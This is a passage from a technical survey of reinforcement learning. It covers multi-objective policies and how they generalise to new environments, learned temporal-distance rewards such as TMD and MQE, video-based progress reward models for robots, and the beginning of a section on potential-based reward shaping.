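3. It improves the policy for the temporary weights, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy. The new probability of each action is proportional to the old probability times $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.
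4. It repeats these steps with the new policy.

Suppose the delivery robot takes A 90% of the time, so its value vector is (9, 1). With equal weights, an ideal point of (10, 10) and a smoothing parameter of 1, care has about 55 times as much weight as speed in the gradient, and the robot shifts towards C. At (5, 5) the two objectives have equal weight and A and C score the same, so the robot's policy stops shifting.

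For finitely many states and actions, Kubo and colleagues prove that the shortfall in utility after $k$ rounds is at most a constant divided by $k$. They also explain that CMDPI avoids the bias from CAPQL's bonus for randomness because CMDPI's penalty is relative to the previous policy and disappears once the policy stops changing.

They tested a neural version on eight tasks with discrete actions. Each method ran for 2 million steps per task, with eight random seeds. PCSAC is a simpler variant that uses the same utility but keeps a CAPQL-style bonus for randomness. PreCo is another preference-conditioned method, and C-MORL produces a set of separate policies. The table gives each method's average rank among the six, where 1 is best.

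| Method | Hypervolume | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| CMDPI | 1.75 | 3.12 |
| PCSAC | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| PreCo | 3.75 | 3.38 |
| CAPQL | 4.12 | 3.50 |
| C-MORL | 4.12 | 3.62 |
| Weighted sum | 4.25 | 3.88 |

CMDPI has a clear overall lead in hypervolume because it rarely did badly, although it came first on only three of the eight tasks. On the standard Deep Sea Treasure, it reached about half the hypervolume of C-MORL. Its lead in expected utility is small compared with the uncertainty, which is about half a rank. The two measures can also give very different results. On Lunar Lander, CMDPI had a higher hypervolume than CAPQL but an expected utility of −8.6, against 12.4 for CAPQL.

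The full algorithm is hard to run stably with continuous actions, so Kubo and colleagues used PCSAC for eight simulated robot tasks. Without a learned model of the environment, PCSAC tied with COLA for the best average hypervolume rank. With a learned model, it ranked ahead of CAPQL and GPI-PD, a model-based relative of GPI-LS.

All of these networks were trained on weights from the whole range, so any test weighting was close to some used in training. Good results show that a network can interpolate between nearby weightings. To test whether it can also generalise to a new region of weights, experimenters would have to leave that region out of training.

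### FP2 and withheld weights

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy, FP2, learns from D4MORL, a fixed set of 1.8 million recorded demonstrations from six simulated robot tasks with two or three objectives each. During training, FP2 takes a recorded stretch of states and actions $\mathbf{x}$, mixes it with random noise $\mathbf{z}_0$ in a random proportion, and learns to predict the direction $\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{z}_0$ from the noise to the recording. It also takes the desired weights and returns as inputs. To act, it starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions until it has a plan.

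Training has three stages:

1. Pre-training uses 70% of the recordings, good and bad, to teach the network a broad range of behaviour.
2. Mid-training continues on the best of those recordings, meaning the ones that no other recording dominates and the next layer behind them.
3. Post-training adapts the network to new weights or a new task with a small amount of extra data and 1,000 updates.

The other 30% of the recordings come from withheld regions of weights. The "Shattered" split leaves gaps inside the range, so the network has to interpolate. The "Narrow" split removes the outer parts, so the network has to extrapolate.

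After two stages, with no data from the withheld regions, FP2 had a higher hypervolume than the previous best method, MODULI, in 11 of 12 comparisons on expert recordings, though most of the differences were tiny. Over all 36 comparisons, which also include noisier recordings, the median gain was about 1% in hypervolume and 29% in sparsity, so the main improvement was that FP2 spaced its solutions more evenly. An older method of generating plans from noise worked almost as well with the same training stages, which suggests that the order of the training data matters more than the type of network.

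Those scores cover the whole front, including the weights that FP2 trained on. A stricter test on the Shattered split measured hypervolume in the withheld regions only:

| Task | New network, 1,000 updates | FP2, zero-shot | FP2, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5.04 | 5.70 | 5.83 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.00 | 5.69 | 5.73 |
| Hopper | 0.91 | 1.95 | 1.89 |
| Walker2d | 4.80 | 4.87 | 5.05 |
| Swimmer | 2.79 | 3.03 | 3.09 |
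| Hopper, three objectives | 2.13 | 3.63 | 3.66 |

The units differ between tasks, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The new network and few-shot FP2 both learned from recordings in the withheld regions. Zero-shot FP2 did not, yet it beat the new network on every task. The extra data raised FP2's results by less than 4% on five tasks and slightly lowered its result on Hopper. FP2 therefore interpolates well, but the new network is a weak baseline because it was trained from scratch for only 1,000 updates.

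High hypervolume also does not guarantee that each customer gets the trade-off they asked for. Yang and colleagues scored the match between requested and actual trade-offs from 0 to 1. In the withheld regions, zero-shot FP2 scored 0.85 or more on five tasks but only 0.54 on two-objective Hopper, which few-shot training raised to 0.60.

### FP2 on a task it has not seen

To test FP2 in new environments, Yang and colleagues trained it on five of the six tasks and adapted it to the sixth with 1,000 updates on data from that task, holding out each task in turn. The adapted FP2 consistently outperformed a new network and a version of MODULI that had the same training tasks, data and number of updates. It also outperformed FP2 without adaptation, so the result shows few-shot generalisation.

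Some of the missing tasks were newer than others. When two-objective Hopper was missing, the training data still included three-objective Hopper, which uses the same one-legged robot and so has the same number of state variables and actions. That case is closer to removing an objective than to entering a new environment. The Ant, with 27 state variables, is a more demanding test. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated two possible causes of the benefit. FP2 may have learned something reusable about trade-offs, or it may have learned how simulated robots move, which would help just as much with a single objective.

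### Defining generalisation across environments

Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, set out to define the problem and measure how well existing algorithms handle it. They describe a family of environments with the same states and actions. A context, such as floor friction, determines the transition probabilities, rewards and starting states, and stays fixed during a run.

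They give two definitions of success, which correspond to the two views of what a set of policies should contain. In the axiomatic version, the agent should learn a global Pareto set, which contains every policy that is undominated in at least one context. In the utility-based version, it should learn, for each weight vector, a policy with the highest utility averaged over contexts $c$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\left[u\big(\mathbf{V}^{\pi}_{c},\mathbf{w}\big)\right]$$

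For the delivery robot, suppose half of all days are icy and ice reduces route A to (2, 0). With weights of (0.7, 0.3), the scores are:

| Route | Value on dry days | Value on icy days | Dry score | Icy score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | (2, 0) | 7 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| B | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

On icy days B dominates A, but A stays in the global Pareto set because nothing dominates it on dry days. If the robot cannot detect ice, it does best by always taking A, for an average of 4.2. If it can, it should take A on dry days and B on icy ones, for an average of 5.5. An agent that observes the context can treat it as part of the state. Otherwise it has to infer the context from experience, for example by noticing that its wheels slip.

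Hypervolume is hard to compare between contexts, because the scale of the returns and the shape of the front both change. Teoh and colleagues therefore rescale each objective in each context so that its lowest value on the best known front is 0 and its highest is 1. They measure hypervolume from the origin and divide by the hypervolume of that best front:

$$\text{ratio}_c = \frac{\text{HV}_{\text{norm}}(\text{front the agent found in } c)}{\text{HV}_{\text{norm}}(\text{best known front in } c)}$$

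When the true front is unknown, specialist agents trained in that context alone supply the comparison.

A ratio of 1 is meant to indicate perfect performance, but a policy adds nothing to the measure if its rescaled value on either objective is 0. On a dry day with fixed routes, the rescaled values are (1, 0) for A, (0.4, 0.4) for B and (0, 1) for C. The boxes for A and C have no area, so an agent that finds both of them scores 0, while an agent that finds only B scores 1. A user with a weighted-sum utility would prefer the first agent. It therefore helps to also check the expected-utility ratio that Teoh and colleagues report, which divides the agent's expected utility by that of the best known front.

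### Eight algorithms in six domains

Teoh and colleagues tested eight multi-objective algorithms in six domains (families of environments), with five random seeds each. Not every algorithm could run in every domain. The environment changed at random after each training episode. In the four domains with varying physics, the agent also saw its last two states and actions so it could infer the conditions. The table shows the algorithm with the best hypervolume ratio in each domain. These ratios are averages over the middle half of the results, while the expected-utility ratios are plain averages.

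| Domain | What varies | Best algorithm | Hypervolume ratio | Expected-utility ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | gravity, wind, engines, starting position | GPI-LS | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Hopper | body masses, joints, friction | MORL/D with weight adaptation | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Humanoid | body masses, joints | MORL/D | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Lava Grid | layout, value of each goal | MORL/D | 0.37 | 0.06 |
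| HalfCheetah | body masses, friction | MORL/D with weight adaptation | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Super Mario Bros. | game stage | GPI-LS | 0.07 | 0.47 |

All the hypervolume ratios are well below 1, but hypervolume and expected utility rank the domains differently. In Super Mario Bros., GPI-LS recovered 7% of the hypervolume and about half of the expected utility. In Lava Grid, the hypervolume ratio is higher than the utility ratio. Recordings of the agent's path explain the low utility. A specialist took direct routes to the three goals, while the agent trained on many layouts wandered at random until it reached them, incurring a penalty for each step.

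These scores mostly measure whether one agent can cope with many conditions, and only partly whether it can cope with new ones. The physical settings in the tests were usually at the edges of the ranges used in training. The exception was an experiment that withheld one stage of Super Mario Bros. from training, although that stage looked similar to three of the training stages. Performance on the withheld stage was close to zero, and Teoh and colleagues conclude that the agents had memorised sequences of moves. That is plausible, but the agents also performed poorly on the stages they had trained on, so they had little skill to transfer.

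Some of the weakness may come from algorithms designed for a single environment. Many of them keep an archive of undominated policies. If the archive holds a policy worth (4, 4) on ice, the best available there, and a new policy is worth (8, 5) on a dry road, the algorithm discards the first, although the second may do badly on ice. The archive gradually fills with policies for easy conditions. Hidden contexts also make a predictable environment look random to the agent. Under a non-linear utility, this can cause the averaging errors that Vamplew and colleagues found in Q-learning. Weighted sums avoid those errors, but Teoh and colleagues suspect that weighted sums may miss some policies that depend on past observations.

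### Is a scalar reward enough to generalise?

Teoh and colleagues also conclude more broadly that a scalar reward is not enough for generalisation. Their main evidence comes from Hopper, where the usual scalar reward is the sum of 1.5 times forward speed, a very small term for control effort, and a bonus for not falling. They trained SAC, a standard single-objective algorithm, on this reward, then used the same reward to compare it with the multi-objective agents in six test environments.

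Several multi-objective agents beat SAC by large margins. The comparison is fair in some respects, since all the agents trained on the same range of environments and several of the multi-objective algorithms are extensions of SAC from the same software library. In other domains, the leading multi-objective agents beat SAC or roughly matched it.

The best policies in Hopper also differed between environments. On the default floor, the best weighting favoured speed, and the robot leaned forward. On a slippery floor, the best weighting put more emphasis on torso height, so the robot stayed upright. In the hardest environment, with a slippery floor, unbalanced masses and loose joints, it favoured height and low control effort. SAC had learned one behaviour for all six environments, and the robot fell in the difficult ones.

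However, Teoh and colleagues picked the best multi-objective policy separately for each environment, after measuring its reward there. If $f_i(c)$ is the reward of policy $i$ in environment $c$, they compared SAC with the left-hand side of

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\max_i f_i(c)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_i\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[f_i(c)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the best that any one of the policies can do if chosen in advance. The difference between the two sides is the benefit of choosing after seeing the results.

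The icy streets example shows how large that benefit can be. Suppose a single-reward robot cannot detect ice and maximises $0.7 \times \text{speed} + 0.3 \times \text{care}$ perfectly. It always takes A and averages 4.2. A multi-objective robot stores A, B and C, and an evaluator picks the best of them on each kind of day, for an average of 5.5. The advantage comes entirely from the evaluator's knowledge of which route worked. With an ice sensor, the single-reward robot would also average 5.5 using the same reward.

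Teoh and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They gave SAC as many runs as there were sampled multi-objective solutions and took its best result in each environment, and SAC still did worse. This corrects for luck, since the best of many noisy results is higher than a typical one. For normally distributed returns, the best of 20 runs is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. But matching the number of runs does not remove the advantage of having different behaviours to choose from. If the robot always leans forward, repeating the test on a slippery floor will not produce an upright gait.

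A stronger baseline would be a group of SAC agents that behave differently, perhaps because they trained with different reward coefficients, with the best agent chosen for each floor as in the multi-objective method. Engineers could also test a fixed number of policies from each method on a new floor and count those trials towards the interaction that method needs. The multi-objective result would then be few-shot, because someone has to test the policies before choosing one.

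The benchmark's design also counts against the claim about scalar rewards. Teoh and colleagues built it so that the agent's observations contain enough information to act optimally in every context. If they succeeded, some policy can recognise a slippery floor from recent movements and change its gait, and that policy would maximise the single reward in every environment. SAC's failure to find it would then be a fault of the training rather than the reward. Training on several objectives may still be a good way to obtain varied behaviour, since the multi-objective agents found better gaits in the same number of environment steps. The Hopper result is good evidence for keeping a varied set of policies when someone can test them in the new conditions.

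## Learned distances to a goal used as rewards

Engineers often find it easier to specify the result they want than to write a reward for each objective. A photograph of a tidy table, for example, can serve as the goal for a cleaning robot. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy takes both the state $s$ and a goal $g$ as input, so one network can learn to reach many goals.

A reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else is easy to define, but the agent may wander for a long time before it first succeeds. A common alternative gives feedback at every step by making the reward minus the distance to the goal:

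$$r(s,g) = -d(s,g)$$

Even the simple success reward usually needs a distance, because an agent rarely reaches exactly the state in the photograph. In *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues (2019) count a goal as reached once the distance falls below a threshold. In either case, the agent's behaviour depends on what $d$ measures.

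### A wall between the agent and the goal

Suppose a robot moves one cell per step on a grid, and its goal is two cells to the right. A wall runs along the column between them, and its only gap is five rows up. The shortest route is five steps up, two across and five down.

| Position on the route | Straight-line distance | Steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 12 |
| Three rows up | 3.6 | 9 |
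| Beside the gap | 5.4 | 7 |
| Through the gap | 5.0 | 5 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty is the straight-line distance to the goal, the reward gets worse on each of the first five steps of the correct route. At a discount factor of 0.9, standing at the wall forever gives a total discounted penalty of 20, and walking round it gives about 24.5, so the best policy is to stay put. At 0.99, standing still gives 200 and walking round gives less than 39, so the best policy reaches the goal. However, an agent that is still learning has to get through the worsening rewards before it discovers this.

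When states are images, a network can compress each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure the distance between embeddings, but this does not necessarily help. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues point out that embeddings trained to reconstruct images ignore how the environment works. Two images of the robot on either side of a thin wall look almost the same, so their embeddings may be close together.

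Temporal distance measures how long it takes to get from one state to another, as in the last column of the table. If the penalty at each step is the number of steps left and the discount factor is 0.9, the total discounted penalty is 120 for standing still and about 48 for walking round.

### Learning temporal distances from recordings

It is not possible to count the steps between every pair of camera images, so networks estimate temporal distances from recorded behaviour. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues train an embedding to reproduce the average number of steps between two states, giving equal weight to each direction of travel. In simulated mazes, an agent that used this distance to judge success learned about as well as one that used the straight-line distance between positions. Using straight-line distance requires someone to specify which parts of the state are positions.

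Averaging the two directions loses information. If a cup takes one step to fall off a table and 30 steps to put back, the averaged distance is 15.5 both ways. Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions for Robotic Manipulation by Observing Humans*, avoid this with direct regression. Their network receives two frames from the same video, in order, and predicts the number of time steps $k$ between them:

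$$\min_\theta \sum \big(d_\theta(s_t, s_{t+k}) - k\big)^2$$

The model was trained on 220,847 short clips of people handling objects, and its predictions were then used as rewards for simulated robot arms that had not appeared in the training data. Combining the learned reward with a reward for success made training up to 18 times faster than using the success reward alone. The transfer is plausible because a single-goal reward does not need accurate predictions of the time left to reach the goal. A robot may move at half a person's speed, but if one state is closer to the goal than another for the person, the same will often be true for the robot.

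Contrastive learning replaces the prediction of times with comparisons. Alakuijala and colleagues also trained an embedding that pulls together frames up to 0.2 seconds apart and pushes apart frames separated by more than 0.4 seconds. In later versions, the network receives a state that a run reached and a batch of state–action pairs, and has to pick out the pair that really came earlier in the same run. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, derive a distance from the solution to this task:

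$$d\big((s,a),g\big) = \log\frac{P(s^+ = g \mid \text{start at } g)}{P(s^+ = g \mid s,a)}$$

Here $s^+$ is the state after a random number of further steps, with smaller numbers more likely. If the agent is certain to reach the goal in $k$ steps, the distance is $k\log(1/\gamma)$, so each step adds the same amount. If the agent might never reach the goal, the average number of steps is infinite, but this distance can still be finite. A 50% risk of never arriving adds $\log 2$ to the distance, equivalent to about 6.6 extra steps at $\gamma = 0.9$.

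### Why recorded behaviour overstates the distance

These methods estimate how long the policy that produced the recordings takes to reach the goal. Suppose a recorded robot reaches a junction and chooses at random between a left door, 6 steps from the goal, and a right door, 20 steps from it. Regression gives the junction a distance of 13. The contrastive formula gives more weight to early arrivals, so its estimate is equivalent to 10.6 steps. Both estimates describe the recorded robot correctly, but the shortest distance from the junction is 6 steps.

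If the distances are learned from the agent's own behaviour, they also change as it improves. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues found that the region within a fixed number of steps of a goal grew during training, because the agent was finding shorter paths. With a fixed threshold for success, the agent could stop further from the goal and still collect the reward. They reduced the problem by fitting the distance to random movements recorded at the end of each run, since a random policy does not improve. The resulting distances are stable but even less like shortest-path lengths.

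Quasimetric networks can shorten some of these distances. A quasimetric is never negative, is zero from a state to itself, and satisfies the triangle inequality, which states that a detour through a third state can never be shorter than the direct distance:

$$d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$$

Unlike an ordinary metric, a quasimetric allows the distance from one state to another to differ from the distance back. A network can guarantee that its distances form a quasimetric through the way it compares embeddings. A simple version takes the largest amount by which any coordinate of the starting state's embedding exceeds the same coordinate of the destination's, or zero if none does. If the embedding is (1, 0) when the cup is on the table and (0, 30) when it is on the floor, the distance from table to floor is 1 and the distance back is 30.

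The triangle inequality lets the network combine recorded runs, a process researchers call stitching. If some runs go from A to B in 3 steps and others go from B to C in 4, the distance from A to C can be at most 7, even if no run made the whole trip. But the inequality alone does not solve the junction problem because, as Myers and colleagues explain, every policy's temporal distances satisfy it, including those of a policy that keeps choosing the wrong door.

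### Temporal Metric Distillation

Myers and colleagues' method, Temporal Metric Distillation (TMD), starts from the contrastive distance and a quasimetric network, then adds two constraints. The network treats a state and a state–action pair as separate points, and choosing an action costs nothing:

$$d\big(s,(s,a)\big) = 0$$

Together with the triangle inequality, this means the distance to the goal from a state is no greater than the distance left after any action available there. At the junction, going left leaves 6 steps, so the estimate can no longer be 13 or 10.6.

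The other constraint deals with chance. The distance after an action has to agree with the average over the states that may follow:

$$e^{-d((s,a),g)} = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[e^{-d(s',g)}\big]$$

If a teleporter sends the agent to a random exit, the learned distance to the goal should reflect all the exits, not only the one nearest the goal. Otherwise, a method could treat the exit as something the agent can choose.

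Myers and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying these constraints leads to the shortest distance, in the discounted sense above, if the recordings cover every state and action. In practice, TMD's training loss penalises breaking the constraints, so a real network satisfies them only roughly, and someone has to choose the strength of the penalties.

On OGBench, a benchmark in which agents learn from a fixed set of recordings how to reach goals, TMD had the highest success rate on 10 of 16 datasets. Its clearest success was with an ant-like robot in a maze with random teleporters, where it reached 49.6% of goals. An earlier quasimetric method without the two constraints reached 0.2%, although its network also had a different design. But on a similar teleporter maze with a simple point-shaped agent, TMD reached 29.3%, compared with 44.4% for a method that learns ordinary values without quasimetric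 structure. Many long tasks remained almost unsolved. TMD succeeded 6.3% of the time with a simulated humanoid in the largest maze when it had only short runs to learn from.

### Learning over many steps at once

TMD's second constraint links each state only to the next one, so information about a distant goal has to pass through many updates. Multistep Quasimetric Estimation (MQE), which Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, instead links a state to a randomly chosen waypoint $k$ steps later in the same recording:

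$$e^{-d((s_t,a_t),g)} \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{k}\,e^{-d(s_{t+k},g)}\big]$$

Sometimes $k$ is 1, which keeps neighbouring distances consistent, and otherwise it is usually larger. On the humanoid's largest maze, this mixture succeeded in 26.5% of attempts, compared with 0% when always using the next state and 1.7% when always looking 50 steps ahead.

The table compares success rates, in per cent, on some OGBench datasets and on all 95 of Zheng and colleagues' tasks. In the "short runs" datasets, the agent must combine several recordings to complete a test.

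| Dataset | MQE | TMD | Best of six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant maze, short runs | 35.1 | 2.7 | 9.2 |
| Ant, colossal maze, short runs | 27.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, short runs | 26.5 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Robot arm in a scene with several objects | 76.8 | 21.9 | 51.3 |
| Robot arm with two cubes, from images | 25.9 | 14.2 | 59.4 |
| Robot arm with a puzzle, from images | 17.9 | 9.8 | 60.1 |
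| All tasks | 36.3 | 13.0 | 18.7 |

MQE's lead is largest on long journeys, such as crossing the colossal maze, which can take 4,000 steps even though each training run covers only 4 metres. A hierarchical method that sets intermediate goals did better than MQE on four of the five robot-arm datasets with image inputs.

MQE also controlled a real robot arm that received only a picture of the desired result. The arm moved one object correctly in 12 of 15 trials, two objects in 10, three in 4 and four in 2. The best competing method succeeded in 10, 6, 1 and 0 trials, respectively. No training recording contained a whole sequence of this kind, so the two successes with four objects are evidence of stitching, though the success rate is too low to be useful.

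The longer updates make MQE's guarantee weaker than TMD's. If the recorded robot wastes time on the way to a waypoint, that time counts towards the distance. Zheng and colleagues prove only that, with finitely many states and actions and full coverage in the recordings, the new policy is at least as good at reaching every goal as the policy that made the recordings. They also plotted the learned distances in one ant maze, where MQE's followed the corridors while those of two older methods still partly resembled straight-line distance.

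### Two goals on a line

Better methods make learned distances more accurate, but even exact distances do not determine how an agent should balance two goals. Suppose a robot moves along a street with one customer at 0 and another at 10, and knows the exact distance to both. At position $x$ between them, the distances are $x$ and $10-x$, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount.

The obvious reward, minus the sum of the robot's distances to the two customers, is −10 at every point between them, so the robot has no reason to move in either direction. Treated as two objectives, the distances produce a straight Pareto front, like the line between routes A and C for the delivery robot.

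Unequal weights break the tie too strongly. With a weight of $w$ on the customer at 0, the reward is

$$-\big[w\,x + (1-w)(10-x)\big] = -10(1-w) + (1-2w)\,x$$

At $w = 0.51$, moving towards 0 always improves the reward, so the robot goes all the way there and ignores the other customer. At $w = 0.49$, it goes to 10 instead.

Squaring the distances gives a single best point, at $x = 10(1-w)$. The robot stops at 5 with equal weights and at 3 with $w = 0.7$, and reaches neither customer in either case. Rewarding nearness instead, for example with $0.9^d$ (a reward of 1 discounted over $d$ steps), sends the robot to the closer customer.

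| Equal-weight reward | At 0 | At 2 | At 5 | Where the robot stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the sum of distances | −10 | −10 | −10 | anywhere from 0 to 10 |
| Minus the sum of squared distances | −100 | −68 | −50 | 5 |
| Sum of $0.9^{d}$ | 1.35 | 1.24 | 1.18 | at the closer customer |

With only one customer, the three rewards rank all positions identically and lead to the same destination. Their differences matter only when the robot adds the rewards for two customers. A learned distance that ranks positions correctly can therefore work well for a single goal but still give the wrong balance between two. If the model doubles every distance to the customer at 0, equal weights act like weights of two to one and send the robot to 0.

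The owner may want the robot to serve whichever customer is closer, to wait between them for an order, or to visit both. The distances are the same in all three cases, so even accurate distances to each goal do not define a trade-off between them, and someone still has to choose one. Visiting both also requires memory, since a robot at 5 should turn right if it has already been to 0 and left if it has already been to 10. A reward based only on the current position cannot express this.

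### Scoring progress from video

A kitchen robot's task is usually given in words, such as "put the fork in the yellow box", rather than as an exact goal state. Researchers therefore train models to estimate from video how much of the task the robot has completed. This progress score resembles a temporal distance rescaled to run from 0 at the start to 1 at completion. The robot can learn from the score itself or from changes in it. Using the changes as rewards is a form of potential-based shaping if each new score is multiplied by the discount factor before the previous score is subtracted.

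The easiest way to label training data is to give frame $t$ of a successful recording with $T$ frames a progress score of $t/T$. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, note that such labels assume that progress rises steadily with time. When every training video ends in success, progress and elapsed time rise together, so a model can score well by recognising how far through a typical video it is, or how far the arm has moved, without checking what has happened to the object. Such a model can misjudge progress when a robot gets stuck or drops something, which often happens during learning. A benchmark made only of successful videos cannot reveal this problem, because a model that tracked only elapsed time would get a nearly perfect score on it.

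Some developers create artificial failures by playing parts of successful videos backwards. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, object that reversed video can be physically impossible and need not resemble a real mistake. They recorded 3,156 runs of two tasks, handling parcels and scanning medicine bottles, and marked 418 stretches in which the robot made an error. Every run ended in success, so the data include recovery but no final failures. A formula, rather than the markings, determines how much progress an error undoes. It lowers the score during an error, at most as fast as the score was rising before. Dropping a bottle may therefore lower the score only a little, even if the robot has to start again.

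### RoboReward's test of 22 models

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models. Each model received a task description and a video, and graded the final result from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (complete success). The test covered 2,831 episodes on 14 types of robot, and people checked every label.

An 8-billion-parameter model that Lee and colleagues had trained for this purpose did best, with a mean error of 0.665 points. GPT-5 mini was second with 0.691, and GPT-5 had 0.811. A model that always answered 3 would have a mean error of 1.2 if all five grades were equally common.

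The errors behind these averages vary widely between robots, scenes and camera viewpoints. GPT-5 had an error of 0.283 on one group of recordings and 1.366 on another. Gemini 3 Pro's error ranged from 0.37 to 1.491, and even the winning model's reached 1.394 on a two-armed robot. An engineer with a new robot therefore cannot rely on the overall score.

Most of the available recordings showed successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures by cutting videos short and by pairing videos with different instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot, for example, becomes a failure if the task is to clean the pot. Without these added failures, the mean error of their smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Its training data still included real failures from one type of robot. The model's error on that robot hardly changed (0.806 with the added failures,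 0.797 without), but what it learned about recognising failure there did not carry over to the other robots.

The scores were accurate enough to train a real robot arm. Lee and colleagues compared success rates over 20 trials after training with different rewards:

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
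| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate of the two models also produced the better policies. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' simulations, in which accuracy and success had a correlation of 0.83. But Zhang and colleagues warn that a better policy does not prove that a reward measures progress faithfully, because results also depend on how the robot explores and on the rest of the training setup.

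### Robometer compares whole runs

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) still uses clock-based labels for successful runs, but adds comparisons. Its model takes two videos and predicts which one better completes the task. This makes failed runs useful even when nobody has labelled their progress, since a failure should rank below a success. The model also compares videos of different tasks and videos with part of the action reversed. The training collection contains more than a million runs. The model receives the same number of frames from each, so it cannot use a video's length as a clue.

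Liang and colleagues measured what each addition contributed, using recordings from laboratories that had supplied no training data. All three measures are better when higher:

| Training | Correlation with time in successful runs | Ranking of failed, partial and successful runs | Gap in final score between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock-based progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
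| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed runs | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The correlation with time hardly changes across the three versions, while the ranking score doubles. All three would have scored equally well on a benchmark of only successful runs, although the first version's rewards barely differed between success and failure.

The improvement carried over to training. With Robometer's rewards, a real robot arm's success rate rose from 20% to 85% on a simple task and from 20% to 70% on a two-stage task. With rewards from the smaller RoboReward model, it reached 55% on the simple task and 20% on the two-stage task. That model often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

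### Yuheng and the choice of scale

*Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model that measures progress against one successful demonstration. The user supplies a few frames from the demonstration and labels each with a progress percentage. For every new frame, the model estimates the probability that it matches each example frame, then averages the percentages, weighted by those probabilities. A frame that matches the 25% example with probability 0.3 and the 70% example with probability 0.7 scores 56.5%.

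Liu and colleagues also stopped basing the training labels on elapsed time. Instead, other AI models described the stages of each task and scored every frame against that description, including frames from failed runs, so a score can stall or fall. The test covered 1,101 runs of 90 tasks that were not in the training data, and 60% of the runs failed. Human reviewers checked or corrected the test labels.

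In the table, overall agreement averages three measures: the order of frames within a run, the order of frames from different runs, and the final outcome. The last column is the mean error in percentage points.

| Model | Overall agreement | Order within successful runs | Order within unsuccessful runs | Error per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuheng, 27 billion parameters | 75.7% | 80.9% | 69.4% | 9.8 |
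| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5% | 81.5% | 66.7% | 12.0 |
| Robometer | 63.5% | 80.1% | 63.2% | 22.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 61.3% | 72.9% | 59.0% | 18.5 |

Yuheng and GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, were effectively tied overall, and both had the same example frames. Robometer and RoboReward cannot use such frames and had only the written instruction, which explains some of their disadvantage. Robometer ordered successful runs about as well as the top two but did much worse on unsuccessful ones. In one run, a robot lifted a fork and then dropped it outside the box. Yuheng's score fell from 68% to 3%, while Robometer's was 71%.

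When Liu and colleagues trained Yuheng with clock-based labels instead, overall agreement fell to 58.5%. Agreement fell less for a smaller version with 4 billion parameters, from 73.3% to 62.7%, which suggests that the larger model was better at learning the shortcut. The clock-based versions also trained without failed runs or comparisons between runs, so the change of labels accounts for only part of the drops.

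Yuheng's percentages depend on how the user labels the example frames. For a video of a robot closing a drawer, Liu and colleagues labelled the middle example frame first as 20% and then as 60%. The model's score for that moment in the same video changed from 20.3% to 59.9%. Relabelling is useful when an engineer wants to emphasise one stage of a task. But if the robot also has a second task and its reward is the sum of the two progress scores, the same relabelling triples the reward for getting the drawer to that point, and may change which task the robot works on first.

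## Shaped rewards and rewards inferred from behaviour

When the distance to a goal is the whole reward, a misleading distance produces a misleading policy. Adding the distance to an existing reward is safer if the addition takes a particular form, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. An engineer chooses a potential $\Phi$, which gives every state a number, and adds the discounted change in potential to each reward:

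$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. The potential is a guess about how promising each state is, such as the negative of a learned distance to the goal. The method still works when the guesses are bad.

### Why the added terms cancel

Over a run through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the shaped return is

$$G' = \big[r_1 + \gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[r_2 + \gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots = G - \Phi(s_0)$$

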